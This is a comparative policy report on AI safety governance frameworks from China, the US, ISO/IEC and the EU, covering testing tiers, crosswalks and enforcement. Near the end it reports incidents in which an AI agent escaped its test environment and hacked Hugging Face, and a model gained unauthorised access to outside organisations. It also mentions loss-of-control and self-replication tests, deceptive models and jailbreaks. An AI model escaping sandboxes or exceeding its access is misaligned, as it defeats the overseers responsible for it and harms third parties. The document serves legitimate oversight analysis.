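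In the model report, the developer describes a single model, explains why it considers the risks acceptable and names the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. The developer also attaches reports from outside testers and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Those samples let a specialist at the AI Office see, for instance, that a model failed a hacking test because the testers gave it broken tools. The developer updates the reports for its most capable models at least every six months.

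The Code's transparency chapter comes with a form for developers to fill in. The Safety and Security chapter has no such form for the framework document, so METR published a template that anyone may copy. The August 2025 version follows the final Code, and METR issued a comparison version that November. An earlier edition, based on the Code's third draft, is also available in French and Chinese.

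METR's template supplies many of the numbers that the Code leaves out. A model reaches the cyber-offence tier if it succeeds half the time on hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. One of the tiers for loss of control begins when a model more than doubles the speed of machine-learning researchers, or succeeds half the time on realistic projects that take experts at least eight hours. The template also lists safeguards by stage. For example, before developing a model in the cyber tier, the company secures the model's weights against most malicious attackers, and before releasing it, checks the identity of customers who want its advanced hacking abilities.

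A company can't adopt the template unchanged. METR warns that the Code doesn't prescribe these tiers, that the safeguards may be insufficient and that some tiers lack a method of measurement. The tier for harmful manipulation is a placeholder. The CBRN tier leaves out radiological weapons, which METR considers not deadly enough, and nuclear weapons, which it considers too hard to build, so a signatory that copied the tier would still have to assess those risks.

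### How TC260 turns its framework into instructions

CCTV News reported that Framework 3.0 puts more emphasis than earlier versions on measures that organisations can carry out. TC260 now organises its guidelines by activity. The 2024 version had separate guidelines for developers, service providers, users in important sectors and the general public.

TC260's 2024 guidelines asked developers to test regularly, define the aims and scope beforehand, use varied test data, combine manual and automated methods, and write a detailed report. They asked service providers to state a product's limits in the contract, and members of the public to read the terms of service and avoid entering sensitive information unnecessarily. The advice to the public is the easiest to follow because one person can act on it immediately without making any other decisions. For developers, TC260 specified who should act,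 what they should do and what evidence they should produce, but "regularly" could mean weekly or every other year, and TC260 set no pass mark.

State television asked the legal scholar Wen Yuheng how companies should turn a guideline into action. According to 央视新闻, he gave reasons for acting, such as winning users' trust. He didn't describe any steps.

TC260 puts most of the steps in separate documents. The newsletter Geopolitechs describes Framework 1.0 as a toolbox and a basis for more detailed rules. In January 2025 TC260 released a draft standards system listing 24 current and future standards. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), standards on the misuse of AI for cyberattacks already existed or were in development, while those on loss of control, agents and testing benchmarks were planned. One planned standard was a guide to building safety guardrails against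 loss of control, but it was unclear whether anyone was writing it. In early 2026 Concordia AI was still waiting for an updated version of the standards system.

TC260's secretariat also issues practice guides, which explain how to apply laws and standards and are quicker to produce than a national standard. Banks, technology companies and government data centres for health, transport and education helped write the January 2026 draft guide on AI applications. They will have to use it themselves, which is probably why it has firm rules on repeating tests and matching a supplier's maturity to an application's risk level.

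| Chinese text | Status | What it adds to the Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Basic safety requirements for generative AI services | Issued February 2024; became a national standard in 2025 | Numerical pass marks for training data and answers |
| Emergency response guide | Issued September 2025 | Severity levels and steps before, during and after an incident |
| Guide on AI applications, general rules | Draft, January 2026 | Yearly tests; maturity that matches the risk level |
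| Guidelines on deploying and using agents | Issued 1 July 2026 | Requirements for each stage of an agent's use |
| Standard on classification and grading | Draft, July 2026 | A method for assigning the five risk levels |
| Guide on interaction between agents | Draft; consultation closed 12 August 2026 | Security rules for agents that deal with each other |

Agents have received the most attention, and Framework 3.0's longest appendix is about them. Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* (2026) dates the separate guidelines on deploying agents to 1 July, ten weeks before the Framework. The regulatory news service MLex reports that an organisation must assess an agent before putting it into use, strengthen its security before deployment, control its permissions strictly throughout and erase all its data when retiring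 it. The building firm with the payment agent could schedule these stages, but it would still need a rule for what counts as passing the assessment.

The draft guide on interaction between agents may cover negotiations between the firm's agent and a supplier's. The earlier Chinese report on agents proposed eight standards and prioritized six of them for the next one to two years, including standards on testing and on classifying agent applications. Concordia AI expects a basic framework standard to come first.

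TC260 sometimes sets very precise requirements. Under its 2024 requirements for generative AI services, a provider must check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. The provider must also put at least 1,000 test questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those that it should answer.

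These tests cover 31 risks, mainly unlawful political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights. The same document has no tests for biological and chemical weapons, deception or self-replication, and only tells providers to pay attention to them. A 90% pass mark would also make little sense for weapons, since it would allow up to 100 bad answers in 1,000.

Compulsory procedures get the clearest instructions. A guide from the city of Guangzhou lists the four documents a company submits to register an algorithm, including a safety self-assessment, and gives the deadline as ten working days after the service starts. No equally simple guide covers the whole of Framework 3.0. Tang Ning, of the cybersecurity industry alliance, suggested to CCTV News that industry bodies could publish collections of worked cases for companies to follow, and develop shared methods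 into industry or national standards. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC technical centre, said companies also need more specific requirements where AI safety overlaps with data security and personal information, because one system can fall under several sets of rules.

### Tools from Singapore, Japan, Australia and Canada

Singapore has spent the longest turning principles into tools. Its 2020 self-assessment guide lists questions for companies on governance, human involvement, operations and communication with customers, with examples of good answers. AI Verify, which the government made open source in 2023, combines such questions with software that tests a model for fairness, robustness and explainability and produces a report. A bank could use it to compare its lending model's error rates for men and women, but would have to decide how large a difference to accept. A separate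 toolkit, Project Moonshot, tests language models.

Singapore's framework for agents predates most other guidance on them. In it, before giving any instructions, IMDA explains what an agent consists of and how its design limits what it can do. This helps a manager who has bought an agent but never built one.

The March 2025 edition of Japan's AI Guidelines for Business has a checklist for all companies and worksheets in which each company writes down its own measures. Japan's AI Safety Institute also publishes a guide to evaluating AI safety, and issued version 1.20 in July 2026. Earlier versions of the guide covered who should evaluate a system and at what stage, and listed sample questions under headings such as privacy and robustness.

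Australia published its Guidance for AI Adoption in two versions: a short one for organisations that are new to AI and a longer one for governance and technical staff. It comes with templates for a company policy and a register of AI systems. A shop owner could fill in the register in an afternoon, listing a chatbot, the person responsible for it and the date of the next check. In 2025, Canada's industry ministry supplemented its voluntary code with a guide for managers, meaning the people who run AI systems. The guide gives less help to developers, although only they can carry out many of the tests for dangerous capabilities.

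The table applies the five questions to the main texts. It uses the 2024 wording for TC260's general guidelines.

| Text | Who | What | When | Evidence | Good enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TC260's Framework, guidelines for developers | Developers | General steps | "Regularly" | Test report | Not stated |
| TC260's requirements for generative AI services | Service providers | Exact tests | Before launch, then regularly | Assessment report | Numbers, for content only |
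| TC260's draft guide on applications | Builders and operators | Grade, test, improve | Yearly and after major changes | Test results, maturity level | Maturity at least equal to the risk level |
| AI RMF with Playbook | Organisation decides | Suggested actions | By stage | Questions for the records | Organisation decides |
| Generative AI Profile | Kinds of roles | Just over 200 suggested actions | For some actions | For some actions | Organisation decides |
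| EU Code | Signatory, which assigns roles | Detailed steps | Deadlines and set points in training | Framework document, model report | Developer sets tiers and justifies them |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management assigns roles | 38 reference controls, with guidance | Planned intervals | Records and audits | Auditor checks the system; company sets risk criteria |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Organisation decides | General procedure | Throughout | Records | Organisation decides |
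| AI Verify (Singapore) | Company or its testers | Questions and software tests | Company decides | Generated report | Company decides |
| Guidelines for Business (Japan) | Developers, providers, business users | Checklist and worksheets | By stage | Completed worksheets | Company decides |
| Guidance for AI Adoption (Australia) | A named accountable person | Six practices | Partly | Policy and register | Company decides |
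| Managers' guide (Canada) | Managers of AI systems | Practices for each principle | Partly | Partly | Company decides |

### From principle to test: one instruction in three versions

A hypothetical developer has trained a language model and wants to know whether it could help a beginner make a biological weapon.

In China, Framework 3.0 sets out the principle of acting promptly against risks to human survival. The older guidelines tell the developer to define the test, run it and write a report, but they don't mention weapons. Framework 2.0 does mention them, but its rule on excluding sensitive data applies before training and doesn't involve testing the finished model. TC260 gives no further instructions.

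The developer can find more detailed tests elsewhere. In February 2026 CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Benchmark, which Concordia AI describes as the most comprehensive overhaul so far. It added tests for misuse in dangerous fields, deception and loss of control. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Lab, presents other tests, including escape scenarios for self-replication. It also reports that a model can become dishonest in unrelated areas when only 1% to 5% of its training data is contaminated. A developer could use that result to decide how thoroughly to check its data. But no TC260 rule ties the decision to release a model to a score on any of these tests.

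NIST's guidance starts with a desired outcome, that the system has been evaluated for safety. The Profile adds a test plan, and draft AI 800-1 adds a comparison between the model and existing tools. A separate NIST draft on evaluating uplift gives advice on methods. A developer that follows all four can design a good trial and report, for example, that beginners with the model scored 20 points higher than those without it. But the guidance doesn't help the developer decide whether 20 points is too much, and the developer doesn't have to show the result to anyone outside the company.

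Under the EU Code, the developer must assess CBRN risk, use methods that are at least state of the art, and try as hard to get dangerous help from the model as a realistic attacker would. It normally brings in outside testers. The Code does not define the risk tier, so the developer writes its own. It then compares the test results with that tier, adds a safety margin, and defends its decision in the model report.

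METR's template has a tier for models that make non-experts significantly more likely to succeed with a chemical or biological weapon capable of killing more than 100 people. Testing that exact ability safely would be impossible, so METR compares new models with Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose developers each decided in 2025, as a precaution, that their model might have reached a similar level. A new model that performs about as well as these on the same kinds of biology tests counts as having reached the tier, unless better evidence, such as a laboratory trial, shows otherwise.

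In an invented example, one of those models answered 70% of a set of biology questions correctly and the new model answers 72%. The developer can stop arguing about uplift and start on the safeguards. It checks the identity of users who want advanced help with biology, filters inputs and outputs, and does not release the model's weights. It also pays testers to look for a universal jailbreak, a single trick that gets around all the safeguards, and proceeds only if they find none in thousands of hours.

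| | Most concrete instruction | What the developer still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| TC260 | Exclude sensitive data; test regularly and write a report | Which dangerous capabilities to test, how, and what score is too high |
| NIST | Plan tests before development; measure what the model adds to existing tools | How much added risk is too much |
| EU Code | Test with strong methods and outside help; compare with a written tier; report to the AI Office | Where to put the tier and how large a margin to add |
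| EU Code with METR's template | Treat a model as dangerous if it matches named earlier models | Which tests to use, and whether METR's tier and safeguards suit the model |

Comparing a model with earlier ones is quick and cheap, whereas trials with human participants take months. But every developer who uses the comparison relies on the same three judgements from 2025. If the companies that made them were too cautious, developers who copy them will spend money on unnecessary safeguards, and if the companies' tests missed something, those developers will miss it too.

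### Too vague, or too heavy?

Sheehan and Singer give an example of vagueness in Framework 2.0, which says that assessment "should be strengthened" to address flaws inherited from open-source models. A company that ran one test last year would comply by running two this year. SESEC, by contrast, praised the same version for "specific and detailed technical recommendations" at each stage of a system's life. Both descriptions can be true, because a framework can cover many technical subjects without giving companies a way to tell when the work is done.

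Chinese industry seems to want more help. In January 2026, four months after Framework 2.0 came out, CAICT wrote that companies urgently needed a comprehensive and systematic framework for action. CAICT had a reason to stress the need, because the same report offered such a framework.

Small companies can have more guidance than they have time to work through. If a firm with 20 employees spent half an hour considering each of the Generative AI Profile's roughly 200 actions, that alone would take 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of one person's time. NIST acknowledges in the AI RMF that small and medium-sized organisations may face different challenges from large ones. The EU Code affects few small companies, and those that sign can ask the AI Office for support with outside testing.

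Defenders of the voluntary frameworks usually say the flexibility is intentional. NIST described outcomes because it didn't want to impose the same requirements on every organisation. Wen argues similarly in China Daily, rejecting any fixed balance between safety and innovation and wanting the level of protection to depend on the specific risks people find. Detailed instructions also go out of date. METR revised its template twice in 2025, and its comparison models are already old.

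This is a good reason to leave the pass mark open, at least in a text for every industry, but a poor one for leaving out the rest. NIST could advise every organisation to name one person who decides, write down the limit before the test and keep the results, without setting the limit itself. The EU Code already works roughly this way. For small companies, a short version of the text would help more than a vaguer one. Australia has written a short version, and Taiwan's AI risk framework of July 2026 has a reading guide that sends companies straight to the table of risks and the chapter on assessing them, while officials are to read the whole document and use its checklist.

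Research on related documents suggests that principles alone have little effect. In 2018, McNamara and colleagues gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 ethical decisions to make. Reading a well-known professional code of ethics beforehand made no observable difference to their answers. In 2020, Madaio and colleagues designed a fairness checklist with 48 AI practitioners. They found that checklists can help turn principles into a routine, but that teams may ignore them or tick the boxes mechanically if the lists don't fit how they work.

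Companies that assess themselves can also overrate their own practices. In a 2024 survey for Australia's National AI Centre, 78% of businesses believed that they were using AI safely and responsibly, but the researchers judged this correct in only 29% of cases. The survey predates the current Australian guidance and didn't test any particular tool, but it suggests that a company filling in its own checklist needs to attach evidence that someone else can examine.

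In 2025, Singapore ran a pilot that matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms to test real applications, including some in health care and finance. One of the participants' main lessons was that an application's context determines which risks are worth testing, and that ready-made test data often doesn't fit. Software such as AI Verify can therefore make tests easier to run, but someone who knows the hospital or bank still has to choose them.

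## How does China's framework compare as a whole with the NIST, ISO and EU documents?

China's Framework 3.0 mainly lists risks and remedies. NIST and ISO/IEC describe a process that an organisation can apply to any risk, and the EU Code sets out a procedure for a few developers to manage a few severe risks. These differences matter most when a new hazard appears.

Suppose two supermarket chains let AI agents set their prices. Nobody tells the agents to cooperate, but they learn that milk stays expensive as long as neither undercuts the other. A manager who checks the agent entries in TC260's risk chapter will probably miss this, because those entries cover one agent at a time. Under NIST's process, she has to work out whom the system affects, which should lead her to the shoppers, but someone still has to think of price-fixing. The EU Code lists collusion between AI systems among the tendencies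 to look for, but it applies to the company that built the model, which might reasonably decide that higher milk prices aren't a systemic risk.

A catalogue is useful to people who wouldn't have thought of a risk themselves, and the matching headings in Framework 3.0 help them find the remedies. But a catalogue needs regular updates. TC260 has issued three versions in three years, while version 1.0 of NIST's AI RMF has been current since January 2023. NIST could leave its process unchanged because the process hardly mentions particular technologies, but NIST needed the Generative AI Profile, itself a list of twelve risks, to make the process useful for chatbots.

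Calling China's framework a catalogue is a simplification. Jiang described Framework 2.0 as a move from a static list of risks to a method for the whole life cycle, and version 3.0 has a separate risk-management framework for agents. But SESEC found that version 2.0 kept the overall structure of 1.0, with principles, risks, technical measures and guidelines. Version 3.0 still centres on pairs of risks and remedies.

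TC260 also assigns work to many more parties. According to CCTV News (央视新闻), version 3.0 connects government supervision, company responsibility, industry self-discipline, public oversight and international cooperation. NIST and ISO/IEC write for one organisation at a time. The EU Code involves the AI Office, but the AI Act sets out most of the state's duties, so a fair comparison of China and Europe has to include the Act.

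Sheehan and Singer compare Framework 2.0 with NIST's framework because neither is binding, but they expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster. By October 2025, nine months after TC260 published its draft plan for AI safety standards, some of the planned standards on labelling AI-generated content were in effect. Sheehan and Singer also think TC260 wrote version 2.0 mainly for Chinese readers, since it released the text during China's cybersecurity week rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later. If they are right, the text is better evidence of what Chinese regulators plan to do than a diplomatic document would be.

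### How the two ISO/IEC standards work

ISO/IEC 42001 tells an organisation how to set up a management system for AI, meaning the policies, roles and routines by which it keeps its AI under control. The pharmacy chain from the earlier example, whose managers accept one dangerous answer a month, would go through roughly these steps:

1. Decide which AI systems and parts of the business the management system covers.
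2. Have senior managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities.
3. Assess the risks, and separately assess how the chatbot could affect individuals and society.
4. Choose measures, compare them with the standard's 38 reference controls, and write down why each control is included or left out.
5. Train the staff, run the system and keep records.
6. Audit the system internally, have managers review the results, and correct what has gone wrong.

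An outside auditor can then certify the chain. AI Standards Hub's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2023) describes a companion standard that sets extra requirements for certifiers, so that they understand the particular risks of AI. The certificate covers the management system, not the chatbot, so the auditor has little ground to object to one dangerous answer a month if the pharmacists recorded their tests and acted on the results.

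The other standard, 23894, helps with the risk assessment in step 3. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023) follows the general risk standard, ISO 31000, clause by clause and adds advice where AI needs it, so the two have to be read together. Its annexes list objectives that AI can affect, such as fairness and privacy, and common sources of risk, such as opaque models and a high level of automation. They also show how risk management can fit into each stage of a system's life. The sources of risk overlap with TC260's inherent risks, but the annexes don't pair them with remedies.

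China has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a recommended national standard, GB/T 45081, which took effect on 28 November 2024. The foreword to the Chinese edition, *Artificial intelligence* (Sun, Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), mentions only minimal editorial changes, including a shorter title. Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and Ant helped to draft the Chinese edition. Australia adopted an identical version in February 2024, according to Standards Australia's *Spotlight on* (2025), and INCITS's *Information Technology* (2024) lists an identical US version. 42001 is therefore the closest these countries have to a shared text.

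Whether China has adopted 23894 is less clear. In September 2025, SESEC (2025) reported that the Chinese working group on fundamental AI standards had adopted two international standards, on terminology and on management systems. The group planned to adopt more, and may have adopted 23894 since. American and European standards bodies had already adopted it by the time of that report, as INCITS's *Information technology* (2023) and iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2024) show.

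A committee other than TC260 adopted 42001. ANSI (2025), the American standards institute, explains that TC260 is the Chinese counterpart of the international subcommittee on information security, while a different Chinese committee corresponds to the one on AI. SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) lists risk-management standards as part of the AI committee's remit. A Chinese company can thus take its list of risks from one committee and its management routine from another, and China's adoption of 42001 doesn't show that TC260 designed Framework 3.0 to fit that standard.

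Europe has a different problem with the ISO approach, which defines risk by its effect on an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act protects people's health, safety and rights. If the pharmacy chain is well insured, a wrong dose may pose little risk to its objectives even though it could seriously harm the customer. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre pointed out this mismatch, and European standards bodies have been writing separate standards on risk and quality management for the Act. The impact assessment in ISO 42001 reduces the mismatch because it covers effects on individuals and society, but the company still decides how much weight to give them.

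### One Chinese word for "safety" and "security"

The word *anquan* appears twice on the cover of Framework 3.0. TC260 translates it as "safety" in the title and as the "security" in "cybersecurity" in its own name. *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* (Mark, 2024), a law firm's note on version 1.0, and CADE's *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework* both use "security" in the framework's name. Because of these different translations, a reader could easily think that China has two frameworks.

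Chinese writers can make *anquan* more precise by adding a word, as in *wangluo anquan* (cybersecurity) and *shuju anquan* (data security). CAICT's January 2026 report contrasts AI *anquan* with both in a single sentence. But AI *anquan* itself can mean preventing accidents, keeping out attackers or protecting the state.

CSIS uses "safety" to mean managing the risks that come from powerful models. That definition would exclude many of the "safety risks" listed in the official English version of Framework 3.0, such as interrupted chip supplies.

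A researcher who counts how often governments mention "safety" would therefore score China highly, partly for entries that an American official would call national security. Someone using a translation that says "security" could make the opposite mistake, grouping the document with texts on policing and defence and missing its passages on models that deceive their testers.

Translating from English into Chinese causes the same problem. NIST lists "safe" and "secure and resilient" as separate characteristics, but *anquan* can mean both "safe" and "secure". The EU Code's only official text is in English, according to the web page for the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A Chinese translator could use *anquan* for both "safety" and "security" in that title, although the Code has separate commitments on what a model does and on who might steal it. The renaming of Britain's AI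 Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute is also hard to express in Chinese without an extra word.

Al-Maamari lists translation as one limit of his comparison, because translated Chinese policy documents can lose legal and cultural nuances. The safest method is to compare the actions each clause recommends or requires and ignore the titles.

### A short crosswalk

The crosswalk below matches eight subjects in the Chinese Framework with provisions in the other texts. "Full" means the other texts cover the subject in comparable depth, "partial" means they cover some of it or approach it differently, and "none" means they have no specific provision. The ratings are rough judgements about coverage, and a full match doesn't mean the remedies are the same.

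| Subject in China's Framework | NIST (AI RMF 1.0 and Generative AI Profile) | ISO/IEC (42001 and 23894) | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque, biased or unreliable models | Full | Full | Partial: only if the risk is systemic |
| Weapons knowledge (versions 1.0 and 2.0) | Full | None | Full |
| Escape from human control | Partial: switching systems off | None | Full |
| Agents' identities and permissions | None: separate projects under way | None | Partial: access to tools is a source of risk |
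| Five common levels of risk | None: each organisation decides | None: each organisation decides | Partial: each developer sets its own tiers |
| Effects on jobs and society | Partial: harm to livelihoods | Partial: impact assessment | Partial: only if the risk is systemic |
| Content that is unlawful for political reasons | None | None | None |
| Supplies cut off by foreign export controls | Partial: suppliers in general | Partial: suppliers in general | None |

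No subject has a full match in all three columns. The EU Code is closest to China's framework in its treatment of catastrophic risks, and the ISO/IEC standards are closest in their treatment of ordinary flaws such as bias. The NIST, ISO/IEC and EU documents therefore differ from one another about as much as they differ from China's.

A table that starts from the Chinese list can't show what the Chinese text leaves out. For example, the EU Code calls for a report to a regulator on each model before its release. TC260's Framework 3.0 has no clear equivalent, although regulators can make spot checks. Organizations can also be certified to ISO 42001, but there doesn't seem to be a certificate for the Framework.

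Governments have also made official crosswalks. In October 2023, NIST and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published one between the AI RMF and AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework. In 2024, NIST and Japan's AI Safety Institute published two between the AI RMF and Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, one comparing key terms and the other matching content. NIST also makes available crosswalks with ISO/IEC standards, including 23894 and 42001.

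A bank in Singapore that has already tested its lending model with AI Verify can use a crosswalk to find which parts of the AI RMF those tests cover, then work only on the rest. But a crosswalk matches provisions on the same subject even if one is stricter, so a yearly fairness test and a monthly one could both match the same line.

NIST and TC260 don't appear to have published a crosswalk between their frameworks. A Chinese company could link them indirectly through GB/T 45081, since it is the same as ISO/IEC 42001, which has a crosswalk to the AI RMF. This would help with roles, records and audits, but not with the risks and remedies in Framework 3.0, which neither crosswalk covers. The existing crosswalks also refer to version 1.0 of the AI RMF, so a final version 2.0 could make them out of date.

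### What comparative studies have found

The most detailed recent comparison, by CSIS, covers, provision by provision, nine texts up to June 2026: six American state bills, the safety chapter of the EU Code, the Seoul commitments that companies signed in 2024, and a proposal from Anthropic. CSIS found that all nine would have developers write a safety framework, publish at least a version of it, and assess and reduce the risks of their models. The texts differ on who in the supply chain has duties, how large a model must be to be covered, which risks count, and how severe harm must be to count as a catastrophe.

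The study can't show whether China is part of this convergence, because none of the nine texts is Chinese. The nine also don't include NIST's framework or the ISO/IEC standards. Framework 3.0 clearly shares two of the four measures, assessing risks and reducing them. Safety frameworks that companies each write and publish are far less central to TC260's approach.

Many of the same people worked on the nine texts, according to CSIS. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported California's failed bill SB 1047 and then chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice-chair for the Code and co-wrote the report that guided California's later law. The same few companies commented on all nine texts. The agreement between the texts is therefore weaker evidence for the shared measures than it would be if nine separate groups had reached it. CSIS calls the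 most widely accepted measures a minimum common denominator.

Al-Maamari's 2025 study does include China, along with the EU, the United States and the UK. He compared policy texts, analyzed recurring themes and examined case studies from fields such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. His criteria for assessing each system included risk mitigation, adaptability and transparency. He concluded that China's central direction allows fast, large-scale implementation but limits public transparency and outside oversight. His discussion of China draws on binding rules, such as the 2023 rules on generative AI, and predates Framework 3.0, so it is more informative about Chinese regulation in general than about TC260's document.

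*One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, a University of Turku essay by the doctoral researcher Xiaotong Sun, covers the EU, the United States and China up to early 2026. Sun found that all three concentrate on high-risk uses and require some transparency, although the EU puts rights first, the United States the market, and China a balance of development and security. Her definition of risk-based regulation is so broad that few AI laws would fall outside it. It includes the EU's four legal tiers, American state laws on discrimination in hiring and housing, and separate Chinese rules for deepfakes and humanlike chatbots.

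Labelling is her best example, since China, the EU and several American states all want people to know when content comes from AI.

### Are the frameworks converging?

Some Chinese experts describe convergence as a goal. Hong Yanqing, the Beijing law professor, told China Daily that Framework 2.0 brought China further into line with international norms and responded to shared ideas such as "trustworthy AI". In version 3.0, TC260 calls for a global governance framework with broad support. China's adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 without changes is firmer evidence of convergence, because companies can use the standard regardless of diplomatic statements.

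The main objection, made by Wang (2026) in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, is that Chinese AI governance treats control of information as a core design requirement. The 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to uphold "core socialist values", and in practice developers have to filter training data and answers. China's proposals for global governance mention privacy but make no commitment to freedom of expression or access to information. China also didn't sign the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights in September 2024.

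The controls can carry over to applications built on the models. Wang cites a China Media Project study of a Ugandan chatbot built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-3. The chatbot repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China and softened criticism of Uganda's government.

Wang draws on binding rules and diplomatic texts, not on TC260's Framework, which does cover discrimination and the misuse of personal data. But Sheehan and Singer, who studied version 2.0 of the Framework closely, reach a similar view of China's priorities. They say China has made binding AI rules mainly to control politically sensitive content, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns.

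Similar wording can make such differences hard to see. Framework 3.0 lists "public oversight" as one of its governance mechanisms. In Europe the phrase would suggest newspapers and campaign groups that publicly criticise a regulator, which they are much less free to do in China. A filter that blocks criticism of the government could help a Chinese company comply with the law. The EU's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, which the same filter could cause in Europe.

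Governments' positions on AI don't divide simply between China and the West. The White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation and diversity from its framework, which moves it away from the EU's concerns as well as some of China's. In early 2026, according to Wang, both China and the United States stayed out of an international declaration on military AI.

The frameworks seem to be converging on methods such as risk assessment, testing before release and monitoring afterwards. They also share some aims, at least where the same event would be bad for every government. No government wants a terrorist to get help from AI with a nerve agent, or an AI agent to attack a power grid without orders, so a test for either risk could be useful in China, the EU and the US.

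A shared test for "harmful content" would fail because countries would grade the same answers differently. For example, a chatbot that accurately describes the killing of protesters in Tiananmen Square in 1989 would pass in Europe but break the rules in China. Better methods for making models refuse requests would help prevent terrorists from misusing them, but would also make China's censorship more effective.

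## Do the frameworks change what developers do?

A developer can safely ignore a voluntary framework until someone with power over the developer, such as a regulator, legislature, court or large customer, starts to rely on the framework.

### From guidance to obligation in China

In China, the regulator has the most influence on what developers do. To offer a chatbot to the public, a company must register it with the CAC, and it first assesses the chatbot against TC260's numerical tests for generative AI services. Those tests began in 2024 as a technical document with no legal force of its own. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed registration, so developers had probably applied the tests to a few hundred products. However, the tests mostly concern content, not catastrophic risks.

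Since September 2025, the CAC's rules and a compulsory national standard have required providers to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata. Sheehan and Singer see this as a sign that the Framework leads to binding standards. The order of events fits this view, but the CAC had already required labels on some synthetic media since January 2023, and it published the draft of the newer rules only five days after Framework 1.0. The rules and the Framework probably came out of the same planning.

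Regulators can also use the text to judge a company's conduct. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng meant this when he called Framework 3.0 a yardstick on CCTV News (央视新闻). If a bank's AI agent leaked customer records, officials would punish the bank under data law, but they could cite the Framework's entry on excessive permissions to argue that the bank should have foreseen the problem. This works only where the text is specific, and its advice to "strengthen" assessments is too vague.

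The legislature has done less. On 28 October 2025 it revised the 2017 Cybersecurity Law for the first time and added Article 20, on AI. The article commits the state to support research, data and computing power, improve ethics guidelines, and step up risk monitoring and safety oversight. Concordia AI notes that it belongs to the law's chapter on support and promotion and creates no new duties for developers. A regulator therefore couldn't use it to fine a company for ignoring Framework 3.0.

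### The EU Code and the AI Office

Developers that sign the EU Code can use it to show compliance with the AI Act. Those that don't sign have to show compliance another way, and the Commission has warned them to expect more requests for information. Signing isn't a complete defence, because the Act grants a formal presumption of compliance only to companies that follow European harmonised standards.

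The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, had 26 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code went further than the Act, and no Chinese developer was on the list. Most of the 26 were too small to have a model with systemic risk, so the safety chapter applied to far fewer than 26 companies.

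The EU's AI Office began enforcement on 2 August 2026 and can now demand documents, evaluate models and restrict access to them. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A developer with worldwide sales of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff at the start, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

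The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, an article by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) dates the letters to 1 September and puts the number of recipients at more than 30. Mätzler writes that the AI Office expected companies to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. Companies that never signed the Code now have to answer questions based on it.

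The most serious cases so far involve two signatories. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. If he is right, the Code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches was of little use in a case where it should have helped.

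Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Euronews first reported this in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin (2026) explains in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office asked about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. One security question was whether developers run their models in environments the models can't escape.

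In September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time" for these providers to get their models under control, and mentioned recalls as a last resort (Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies. Formal investigations could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

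Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. The Commission could also argue that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and that an agent inside another company's servers is operating in those conditions. If the exemption does apply, the Code's signatories have promised more than the Commission can enforce under the Act, because they also agreed to manage risks during development.

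### Contracts and state laws in the United States

Federal law doesn't require private developers to follow NIST's framework, but the government can set conditions when it buys AI. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to test high-impact AI systems before using them, assess their effects and stop using any that fall short. Agencies need information from their suppliers to do this, so the requirements tend to end up in contracts. Contract terms also change with the government's priorities. In December 2025 the same office told agencies to require that language models be truthful and ideologically neutral, which has little to do with preventing catastrophes.

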